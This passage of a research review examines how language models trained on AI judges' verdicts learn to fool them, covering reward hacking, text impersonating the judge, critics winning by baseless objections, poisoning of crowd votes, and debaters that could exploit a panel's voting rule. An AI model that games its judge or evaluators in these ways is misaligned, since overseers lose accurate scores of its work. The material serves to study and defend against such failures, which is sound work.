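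Most of the wrong answers the judges accepted were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, every step was right until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Of 220 such answers Wang examined, 127 set the problem up incorrectly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. They were generally no longer than the wrong answers the judges rejected, so a researcher could not have caught them by looking for unusual length.

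Wang also repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger model gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges probably caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so it might not have improved under any judge. However, training on the weakest judges' ratings nearly destroyed its ability to solve the problems, while training on true answers did not make it noticeably worse.

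A developer who watched accuracy during training could have mistaken these runs for successes. In 11 of the 12 model-judge combinations, the model's solutions during training became more accurate at first. Wang checked four of these combinations and found that the model's random samples had mostly moved closer to the answer it was already most likely to give. The accuracy of that answer had not detectably changed.

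### What the correction would report

Suppose a researcher measured the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's error rates before training and used them to score the smaller model afterward. J was 0.80 − 0.161 = 0.639. If sensitivity stayed at 0.80 and 33% of the answers were correct, the judge would accept 0.80 × 0.33 + 0.47 × 0.67 = 57.9% of answers after training. The Rogan–Gladen estimator would then give

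corrected score = (0.579 − 0.161) / 0.639 = 65%,

nearly twice the true accuracy.

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, J was 0.535 before training. At the final accuracy of 25%, the judge would accept 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.86 × 0.75 = 84.5% of answers, and the corrected score would be (0.845 − 0.265) / 0.535 = 108%. A researcher can tell that something is wrong when the score is impossible, but 65% looks like the result of successful training.

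These calculations are illustrations, because the published false positive rates come from randomly sampled answers to training problems, while the accuracies come from the model's most likely answers to 200 other problems. The calculations also assume a value for the judge's sensitivity after training. If training made the judge accept more correct answers too, the corrected scores would be even higher.

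Wang's figures include the share of those 200 answers that each judge accepted, so a second calculation can avoid part of this mismatch.

| Judge | Stage | Answers accepted | Corrected score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7) | Before training | 47% | 48% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | After training | 58% | 66% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | Before training | 57% | 57% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | After training | 91% | 121% | 25% |

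The corrected scores were already 15 and 24 points too high before training. One likely reason is that the judges found the model's most likely answers more convincing than the random samples used for calibration. Training increased the overestimate by another 17 points with the stronger judge and 64 with the weaker one, although it did not make the model more accurate in either case.

### A critic that argues against each answer

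In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent prevents this. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) means training on an AI judge's verdicts. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

In their form of debate, the model writes a solution, then acts as a critic and argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favor the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Training improves the model in both roles. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the solver's first answer matters after training, because the critic exists to make the reward more accurate.

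Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered

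(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. The gain of about 2 points is small, but a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. Training that levels off is therefore much safer than training that peaks and then declines.

The comparison pools only three runs without a critic and four with one, and the benchmark with true answers comes from a single run. The team also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could delay judge hacking by itself, so the critic's arguments may not explain all of the longer stability.

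Kenton and colleagues measure the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. It is closely related to J:

MCC = J × √[θ(1 − θ) / (*a*(1 − *a*))],

where θ is the share of correct answers and *a* is the acceptance rate. The MCC fell steadily without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one. This shows that the judge's verdicts remained informative, but not that its error rates stayed constant. In an earlier example, the debater raised the judge's sensitivity from 0.9 to 1 and its false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.3. If 60% of answers are correct, the MCC rises from 0.71 to 0.76, yet the corrected score is 14 points too high. Even if a critic keeps the judge useful for training, a researcher may still need to recalibrate it before using it to score the model.

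Testing on new questions solves the problem only if those questions have trusted answers. Kenton and colleagues found that success at convincing the judge carried over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while the skills needed to answer them vary more.

### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic can exploit the judge's errors as well. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that in preliminary runs without word limits, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy then collapsed. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit. They conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the developer restricts the players.

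The limits may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error, which can take more than 150 words. Even with the limits, the critic did not always argue well. It pointed out real gaps in the solutions but also used all caps and demanded that the judge reject them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute part of the critic's advantage to the order of play, since the critic can adapt to the solution but the solver has to anticipate every possible critique.

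Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by another team, in which a critic also argued against a solver model's answers to math problems. The solver's answers became more accurate while the judge became less accurate. The critic learned to make harsh, baseless objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In training with the weaker of two judges, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 steps, but the solver kept improving.

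Several differences in design may explain why the judge held up better at Google DeepMind:

- **Difficulty.** The other team used an easier benchmark that its model could already mostly solve, and limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think the limit was a way to create room for improvement, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from learning to work within it. Their own problems were hard enough that the model still had to learn both to solve them and to criticize solutions.
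- **Length.** Each of the critic's turns could also run to 768 tokens, several times the word limits at Google DeepMind.
- **Judge.** The weaker judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite started out about as good at the problems as the model it judged.

The other team reported a single random seed for each setup, so chance may account for some of the difference.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. A critic that makes the judge reject nearly everything lowers the reward for all attempts, but correct ones can still earn more than wrong ones. If the critic lowers the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct answers and from 20% to 10% for wrong ones, a correct answer still earns three times as much as a wrong one on average, so training can continue to favor correct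 answers.

Training can work as long as J stays above zero, but an accurate score requires the researcher to know both error rates. If the solver's accuracy rises from 60% to 80% in this example, the judge accepts only 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 26% of its answers after training. Correcting this figure with the judge's old error rates gives (0.26 − 0.2) / 0.7, or about 9%. The researcher would wrongly conclude that training had sharply reduced the solver's accuracy.

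Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues supports this distinction. They weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. They then instructed the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The solver soon learned to solve the problems despite its instructions, because that was an easier way to win. The critic continued to invent errors and the judge continued to believe them, but the solver reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in debates without these instructions.

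Letting the solver reply to the critic also helped when the judge was weakened. The replies slowed the decline in the judge's performance, and the solver nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the full-strength judge and no replies. Replies made no difference with the full-strength judge.

### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues, who did not train their models, found that critics helped in only three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, wrongly accepted answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all items. Their explanation is that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

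The judges in those pairings checked the answer for themselves in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. In one of the other pairings, the judge checked in 67 to 82% of consultancies but only 16 to 31% of debates, so the critic's presence seems to have made it less careful. The experiment had only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so it cannot show which condition matters more.

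Training can weaken the first condition by changing the critic's goal. Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree with an answer, so an objection was informative. Kenton and colleagues' critic received more reward whenever the judge rejected the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. When a critic objects to everything, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to rely entirely on the content of the objection.

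Rewarding the critic for honesty may not be an easy solution. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward the critic whenever the judge reached the right verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions accurately when they trained it as the judge, so it struggled to convince the judge rather than to recognize the truth.

Whether the critic needs training at all is less clear. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this with best-of-*n* selection, which picks the answer that the judge rates highest from *n* random draws. The group's main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer. If *r* is an answer's rank among the 50, with 50 the highest, the chance of selecting it is

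(*r*/50)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*n*.

The top-rated answer therefore has a 2% chance of selection when *n* is 1, 18% at 10 and 33% at 20. Raising *n* simulates stronger optimization without any training. The researchers can use the same calculation to favor the critiques that lower the judge's rating most, so they can optimize each side separately.

Selecting answers by the judge's rating alone eventually lowered accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs, although the judge accepted more of the answers. The same selection raised accuracy on visual puzzles by about 20 points. Adding an unoptimized critic reduced this judge hacking on programming problems and proofs. Selecting the strongest critiques had no measurable further effect on average. A reply from the solver helped on programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs. These results come from only 28 questions,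 and the debaters could not use hidden reasoning.

By contrast, in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debating against a critic that did not learn worked no better than having no critic. The results may differ because best-of-*n* selection treats each question separately. A model in training can learn a strategy that gets past a fixed critic on many questions, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method would miss such strategies.

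An older experiment also found a benefit from training both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to debate the kind of questions Michael and colleagues used, about stories hidden from the judge, with one debater assigned to each answer. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement.

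Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge, partly because the original version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. They also showed the judge two consultants' speeches side by side, one for each answer. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, even though neither consultant had seen the other's arguments. Debate's benefit may therefore come more from giving the judge a case for both answers than from rebuttal.

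Arnesen and colleagues tested the judge's choice between two fixed answers, so their result does not show whether debate makes a model's own answers better. Because the text was hidden from the judge, debaters also had a useful way to improve, which was to find better quotations, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. In the math experiments, by contrast, the judge could already see the whole problem.

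### Judges that reason before they score

Wang's judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, which may have made them easier to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared such judges with ones that reason before scoring. Their tasks included open-ended requests with no answer key, so they used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference standard. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained three models to earn high scores from those judges.

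All the models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received high scores from the judge and low scores from the reference. Larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges, the reference's scores rose too, but when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of the trained models, they found that it consistently manipulated the judge instead of doing what the user had asked.

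The same responses also misled GPT-4.1, which scores a widely used benchmark called Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed this 8-billion-parameter model above several much stronger ones. The other two trained models did worse on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues changed the reference's instructions several times to address the manipulation, but the reference still did not detect it.

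The reference served as the answer key, but it was wrong in the same places as the reasoning judge. A researcher who compared the two would have seen them agree and concluded that the judge was accurate. A second opinion from GPT-4.1 would have made the researcher more confident in that conclusion. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may share weaknesses because OpenAI developed both.

Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges on the reference's written reasoning as well as its scores. When they left out that step, the models trained against the judge fooled it but not the reference, as they had with non-reasoning judges. Close imitation may also have copied the reference's weaknesses, so that a model trained to exploit the judge learned to exploit the reference too.

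Tests before training did little to predict the manipulation. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but training against the two judges had very different results. The manipulation also became effective late. The reference's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so a shorter trial would have missed most of the effect.

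### The judge's quality or the gap between model and judge

Researchers disagree about what determines how fast and how far a model hacks its judge. Kenton and colleagues describe the problem as worse when the judge is weaker than the model, which suggests that the gap in ability matters. Wang argues that the judge's quality may matter more. In that case, a good enough judge might stay reliable across a range of models, whereas if the gap is what matters, every judge will become less reliable as models improve.

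Most experiments cannot separate these explanations. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the model hacked it faster, but this change both lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap. Liu and colleagues also changed both factors at once when they replaced a small judge with a larger one.

Wang therefore compared different models and judges. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger advantage over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. But after about 26 steps, the 3-billion-parameter judge was accepting half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, while the 7-billion-parameter judge took about 90 steps to reach that point. If the size of the advantage determined how quickly a model hacked its judge, the smaller model should have taken at least as long as the larger one.

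Across all 12 combinations, the final depth of judge hacking correlated at −0.69 with the judge's initial AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Its correlation with the gap was only −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. Neither the initial AUC nor the gap correlated clearly with the speed of hacking. Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the situation that worries researchers most, in which the judge is much weaker than the model. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it could solve about as many of the problems. The size gap had no apparent effect, but this judge ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers. The larger judge that Wang compared it with, paired with the same model, accepted 98%, so the smaller judge had almost no room to do worse.

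The judge's initial quality also doesn't fully explain the results. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had similar AUCs against the smaller model, between 0.83 and 0.89. By the end of training, the Qwen judge was accepting 37% of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%. Wang looked for a better predictor among measurements taken before training and tested the most promising one on three new judges. The result was inconclusive, and AUC predicted the outcome at least as well.

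Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimization will eventually find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. If so, a better judge or a smaller gap may only delay judge hacking. An opponent may prevent it, since a critic that keeps learning can adapt to the solver's new strategies. However, the evidence for this so far comes from math problems, and getting it required limits on the critic. None of these experiments offers a reliable way to predict the judge's final error rates, so researchers have to measure them again after training.

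## Tests of voting and aggregation under attack

The models in those training experiments had to persuade only one judge. A panel ought to be harder to fool, because an argument that persuades one judge may not persuade the rest. Two lines of research bear on this. In one, researchers add dishonest raters to a crowd and measure how well different ways of combining the votes withstand them. In the other, researchers check whether several honest judges who read the same material do better as a group than one judge alone.

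### Crowds with dishonest raters

The theorems about adversarial labelers cover worst cases, while simulations show how common methods behave against particular kinds of attack. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) added fake raters to four real sets of crowd labels until half of all the labels came from fake raters. The fake raters answered every question. Some were spammers, who answered at random, and others were colluders, who all gave the same randomly chosen answer.

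The Dawid–Skene method kept its accuracy against spammers on all four datasets because it gives little weight to raters who guess. Majority voting doesn't reduce their weight, and it lost accuracy on two of the datasets. Colluders sharply reduced the accuracy of both methods. Their constant agreement skews the Dawid–Skene results, just as the agreement of the three steered judges did.

Ten colluders can reduce a majority vote to about chance on two-option questions with ten honest labels each, the number of labels in three of the datasets. The colluders all give the same randomly chosen answer, so they win the majority if even one honest rater agrees with them. Their answer is right half the time, so apart from ties, the majority is right on only about half of the questions. Without colluders, a majority vote with eight labels per question was right about 90% of the time on one of these datasets.

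Ueda and colleagues proposed giving less weight to raters who answer many questions, which improved every method they tested against colluders. But the fake raters answered all the questions while most real raters answered only some, so the fake ones were easy to pick out. The remedy would do less against colluders who answered as few questions as everyone else.

*Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) simulated a crowd of 40 ordinary raters, who were right about 60% of the time on average, and five experts, who were right about 85% of the time. It then added up to 40 adversaries who were right only about 15% of the time. Two methods that used the raters' records to estimate how likely each answer was to be right kept their accuracy until there were roughly 24 adversaries, or about 35% of the crowd. A vote weighted by each rater's record did worst, falling below a plain majority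 vote when adversaries reached about 30%.

The weights in that vote depend on how often a rater has agreed with the crowd's earlier verdicts. Adversaries who win some early votes gain weight and honest raters lose it, which probably explains the rapid decline. The two better methods also learn from earlier verdicts, but they can treat the answers of a rater who is wrong 85% of the time as evidence for the opposite answer. They also use the experts' answers when their confidence in a verdict is too low, so part of their success may come from having trusted raters available. Even so, their results became much more erratic as adversaries joined. The simulated adversaries made their mistakes independently, which is easier to handle than collusion.

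The Dawid–Skene method copes with raters who always contradict the honest ones, because it soon rates them as unreliable. In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) showed that it is more vulnerable to malicious raters who take care to appear reliable. They assumed that the attacker knows every honest label, and measured the attack's success by how many final answers it changed and how reliable the malicious raters appeared.

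Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied numerical ratings, including a dataset in which raters scored the emotion in 700 texts from −100 to 100. When 10% of the raters were malicious, the combined scores of the targeted texts typically shifted by about 10 points (the mean squared change was 93.69). At that share, a text with ten honest raters has only one malicious rater. At 20%, the aggregation method gave the malicious raters more weight than the honest ones.

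Fang and colleagues also tested two defenses, both of which substantially reduced the errors. The first divides each item's ratings into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so a few extreme ratings have little effect. The second removes the raters who most influence the results, but it requires the researcher to know that an attack is under way and how many attackers there are.

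Crowdsourcing platforms often check their raters with test questions whose answers are known. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed that raters who work together can identify these questions because their number is limited. In the paper's experiment, raters who knew which questions were tests spent more time on them but did not neglect the others, so overall quality rose. That result depended on what the raters wanted. If raters who want to mislead can recognize the test questions, their good results on those questions are no evidence about the rest of their work.

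### Human panels that read a debate

The attackers in those studies control only their own answers, whereas a debater has no vote and tries to persuade the people who do.

Most debate experiments give each debate to a single judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues (2026) also tested panels. Their judges were several AI models and 507 human participants across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, each in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a correct belief about the general topic and half with a false one. They chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after reading the debate.

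| Format | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. The voting rows give the share of groups that were right, and the other rows give the share of individuals. For the votes, Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people from the single-judge and human discussion experiments instead of recruiting separate participants.

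Weighting the votes by confidence produced the highest accuracy, but it may have added very little. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups of about three people each. Under both voting rules, the number of groups with the right answer rose by 14, from 31 to 45 in the plain vote and from 33 to 47 in the weighted vote, so the weighted vote only kept the two-group lead it started with.

It is also unclear whether either vote beat a typical individual. The percentages imply that the people whose verdicts went into the votes were right about 47% of the time before the debate and 61% afterward. If each person has a chance *p* of being right and errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

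*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

This gives 46% before the debate and 66% after it. Voting amplifies the way individuals lean, so a group does slightly worse than its members when they are right less than half the time, and better when they are right more often than that. Most of the improvement in the votes therefore came from the debate, which raised individual accuracy above 50%.

The 62.5% and 65.3% are close to what independent errors would produce. But with 72 groups the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the results are also consistent with a vote being no better than one person. Carro and colleagues also balanced participants with correct and false beliefs, so errors were more varied and more likely to cancel out in a vote than in a population where nearly everyone shares the same misconception.

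In this experiment, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. That is a reason to give confident judges more weight, but a persuasive model can also make people confident for no good reason. Participants who heard from a lone consultant became more confident but no more accurate. If votes are weighted by confidence, one misled judge at 90 outvotes two correct judges at 40 each.

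After the debate, groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, but their accuracy barely changed. In the mixed format, where each of the two AI models argued for one of the statements, accuracy rose slightly during discussion, but the rise could easily be chance.

### AI panels and the judges who give way

In the AI panels, Carro and colleagues told each judge at the start what to believe about the topic. Panels of three had two judges with the correct belief and one with the false one, or the reverse. Panels of seven split four to three. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on five models from three companies, and their judges were assigned different demographic profiles.

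No panel format significantly raised accuracy above its pre-debate level. In uniform panels of three, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with a majority vote and from 52.5% to 55.3% with a weighted vote. When the judges had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell significantly during discussion, from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three in any format.

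These results are weaker evidence about voting than they may seem, because the design kept the votes close to 50%. In one set of uniform three-judge panels, judges with the correct belief were right 97% of the time after the debate, and judges with the false belief were right only 4% of the time. If errors are otherwise independent, a panel with two correct believers reaches the right verdict about 94% of the time and a panel with one does so about 7% of the time, for an average of 51%. The vote returned the belief that most of the judges had been given, and a seven-judge panel split four to three would do the same. The instructions may also have confused the judges, who were asked to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

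The discussions are more informative because they show which judges changed their minds. In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate switched sides 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. For panels that did not have to agree, the next table separates minority judges who were right from those who were wrong.

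| Panel | Right minority judge gives way | Wrong minority judge gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, 7 judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse, 3 judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, 7 judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges who were right gave way more often than judges who were wrong, even though they had been more confident on average. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels, or that judges with false beliefs hold to them more firmly. The difference was not statistically significant after controlling for confidence, so it could also be due to chance. The evidence that diversity reverses the pattern is strong for panels of seven but not for panels of three.

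Discussion also raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, a significant gain. These panels had been right 61.3% of the time before the debate, so the net gain was only 3 points, which is consistent with the finding that no format improved on the starting point. The judges differed in both model and demographic profile, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels.

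A second study, *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), found no benefit from mixing models. Panels of three small AI judges criticized one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, and accuracy fell in every configuration, including one with different types of model.

These discussions could help a debater. It may need to persuade only two of the three judges, because the third might then give way to the other two.

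### How correlation limits a panel

Kohli found that nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones. The calculation used a formula from survey statistics that shows how much less each additional judge adds when the panel's errors are correlated.

Suppose *k* judges have similar error rates, and write *v* for the variance of one judge's errors. If the judges err independently, the variance of the panel's average error is *v*/*k*, so every judge makes the average more stable. If any two judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, each judge also shares some variation with the other *k* − 1, and the variance becomes

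*v*[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*.

The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally stable. Setting *v* divided by that number equal to the expression above gives

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/*r*, which is the most that a panel of any size can provide.

| Average correlation | 9 judges | 99 judges | Upper limit |
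|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The last row uses the correlation that Kohli found among nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. Five judges would already provide nearly 2 effective votes, so the other four would add very little.

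The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Kohli estimated that judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94% on the first task. Better ways of combining the votes, including the Dawid–Skene method, closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the answer key.

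Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, so they all chose the same wrong answer on more than half of those. If each judge had chosen between the two wrong answers independently and with equal probability, all nine would have agreed on only 1 in 256 such items.

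The answer key may account for some of the shared errors. Kohli drew a third of the items from those people disagreed on most, and several judges could share a reasonable interpretation that most people rejected. But sorting the items by how much people disagreed explained only a small part of the gap. A different task, in which judges choose the better of two responses, also gave about 2 effective votes.

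Laddha and colleagues found a similar limit in a task with a clearer answer key. Their judges marked solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and could see the reference answer. The best panel of three was right on 89.61% of 64,824 items, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, a difference of about 39 items that is well within chance. A panel of three judges with 89% accuracy and independent errors would have been right nearly 97% of the time.

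Low correlation does not guarantee a useful panel either, because judges can disagree when none of them is reliable. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used a panel of AI judges to score 60 debates between models, and only 38.3% of the decisions were unanimous. The paper treats this as a sign of poor reliability and does not base its main conclusions on the panel's verdicts.

### When a jury amplifies an argument

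In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes human juries as a partial remedy for judge hacking. Voudouris argues that debaters can steer a debate toward the judge's blind spots. A jury helps if its members have different blind spots, but if they share them, combining their votes can make the error worse.

The table shows when each of these happens. It gives the change in the chance of a wrong majority when an argument makes every juror 10 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong answer, assuming that jurors otherwise err independently.

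| One juror's chance of error | 9 jurors | 99 jurors |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | From 0.1% to 2% | Stays near 0% |
| From 45% to 55% | From 38% to 62% | From 16% to 84% |

On an easy question, using a jury removes nearly all of the argument's effect. On a question that already divides people, the same argument has more than twice as much effect on a jury of nine as on a single juror, and nearly seven times as much on a jury of 99. Effects of about this size are realistic, since the writing styles in the detective debates moved verdicts by 8.6 points. Developers want to use debate mainly on hard questions, where people are more likely to be close to evenly split.

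Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata ask how a jury's design should handle confidence, diversity, discussion and a mix of human and AI jurors, and argue that a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater could steer it toward, not only typical ones. Carro and colleagues offer early evidence on the four design questions, but acknowledge that their results describe average cases because their debaters argued for fixed, assigned statements.

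### A debater that learns the voting rule

Neither line of research includes a debater trained against a panel. In the crowd studies, honest raters' opinions stay the same whatever the attackers do. Kohli's experiment used items that were not written to mislead the judges, and Laddha and colleagues used models' genuine attempts to solve the problems. The debaters in the experiments by Carro and colleagues argued to persuade, but they were not trained on the judges' verdicts and had no information about the judges' beliefs.

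Training could teach a debater to exploit both the judges and the voting rule. In the earlier example, a debater persuaded exactly five of nine judges on some questions and none on the rest. Each judge was wrong 20% of the time, but the majority was wrong 36% of the time. If the five judges are picked at random for each of those questions, the average correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.375. The formula then gives 2.25 effective votes, slightly more than for Kohli's panel. A researcher who checked only this number would find nothing unusual, although the majority vote is much less accurate than any single judge.

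Checking for suspicious agreement would not reveal this strategy either. *When Consensus Acquits*, a theoretical paper on courts by Dewan, distinguishes two ways to capture a group of judges. If someone forces all of them to agree, the consensus itself becomes suspicious, and the best defense is a rule that refuses to convict on it. Someone who controls only enough judges to decide the outcome leaves genuine dissent on the record, which calls for a different defense. A debater rewarded for winning majority votes gains nothing from persuading more judges than a majority requires, so training may favor narrow wins.

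Requiring a larger majority would make narrow wins harder. With the same average of 1.8 wrong votes per question, a debater that needed seven votes could win on at most 1.8/7 = 26% of questions, down from 36% with five. But the stricter rule would also block some correct verdicts. Nine judges with 80% accuracy and independent errors reach at least five correct votes on 98% of questions, but at least seven on only 74%.

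AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* examined 14 AI judges that tended to accept too many answers. One of its remedies is a minority veto, which rejects an answer if a few judges reject it. This makes sense when the judges are too lenient. But critics in debate training can learn to win rejections with baseless objections, and under a minority veto they would have to persuade only a few judges.

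## Ways to score oversight when the debater adapts

Adding judges does not recover the judges' error rates once a debater has changed them. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), without calibration data from the setting under test, adding judges gives a single estimate only if we assume a model of their errors, such as three judges who err independently and do better than chance. When the debater steers the judges, their errors are no longer independent. Four other designs remain usable, and each drops a different assumption.

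| Design | No longer assumes | Still assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind labels on a random sample | Anything about the judge | The labels are right | Hundreds of expert labels per score |
| Fresh labels combined with verdicts | Error rates carry over from an earlier debater | The labels are right, and the debater stays the same afterward | New labels for every debater and training stage |
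| Calibration on a debater built to persuade | The scored debater persuades no better than an ordinary one | It persuades no better than the one built for the test | Training a persuader, and questions with known answers |
| A range instead of one number | The exact error rates are known | The rates lie within stated limits | A less precise answer |

### Blind labels on a random sample

The simplest design scores the debater without using the judge's verdicts. After the debates end, the researcher picks some of the questions at random, and experts who have not read the debater's arguments work out the answers. The score is the share of the debater's answers to these questions that match the experts' answers. The debater cannot sway the experts with its arguments, and it cannot behave better on the selected questions because they have not been selected when it debates. It is safer to hide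 the debater's answers from the experts too, since participants in Recchia and colleagues' study grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them.

If *n* is the number of labels, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √[θ(1 − θ) / *n*].

If the true share of correct answers is near 0.6, a margin of 5 points requires 0.24 × (1.96/0.05)² = 369 labels, and a margin of 3 points requires 1,025. The formula doesn't include the total number of questions, so 369 labels are enough for a 5-point margin on ten thousand questions or ten million. Small pools require fewer labels, such as 270 for the same margin on 1,000 questions.

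The same labels can be used to score the judge. If the judge is right 84% of the time, about 207 labels are enough to measure that accuracy to within 5 points. Measuring the false positive rate takes more labels, because only wrong answers provide information about it. An audit of 370 answers would include about 148 wrong ones, which is enough to measure a false positive rate of 0.5 to within 8 points. Measuring the difference between two debaters to within 5 points takes about 740 labels for each debater if they answer separate sets of questions.

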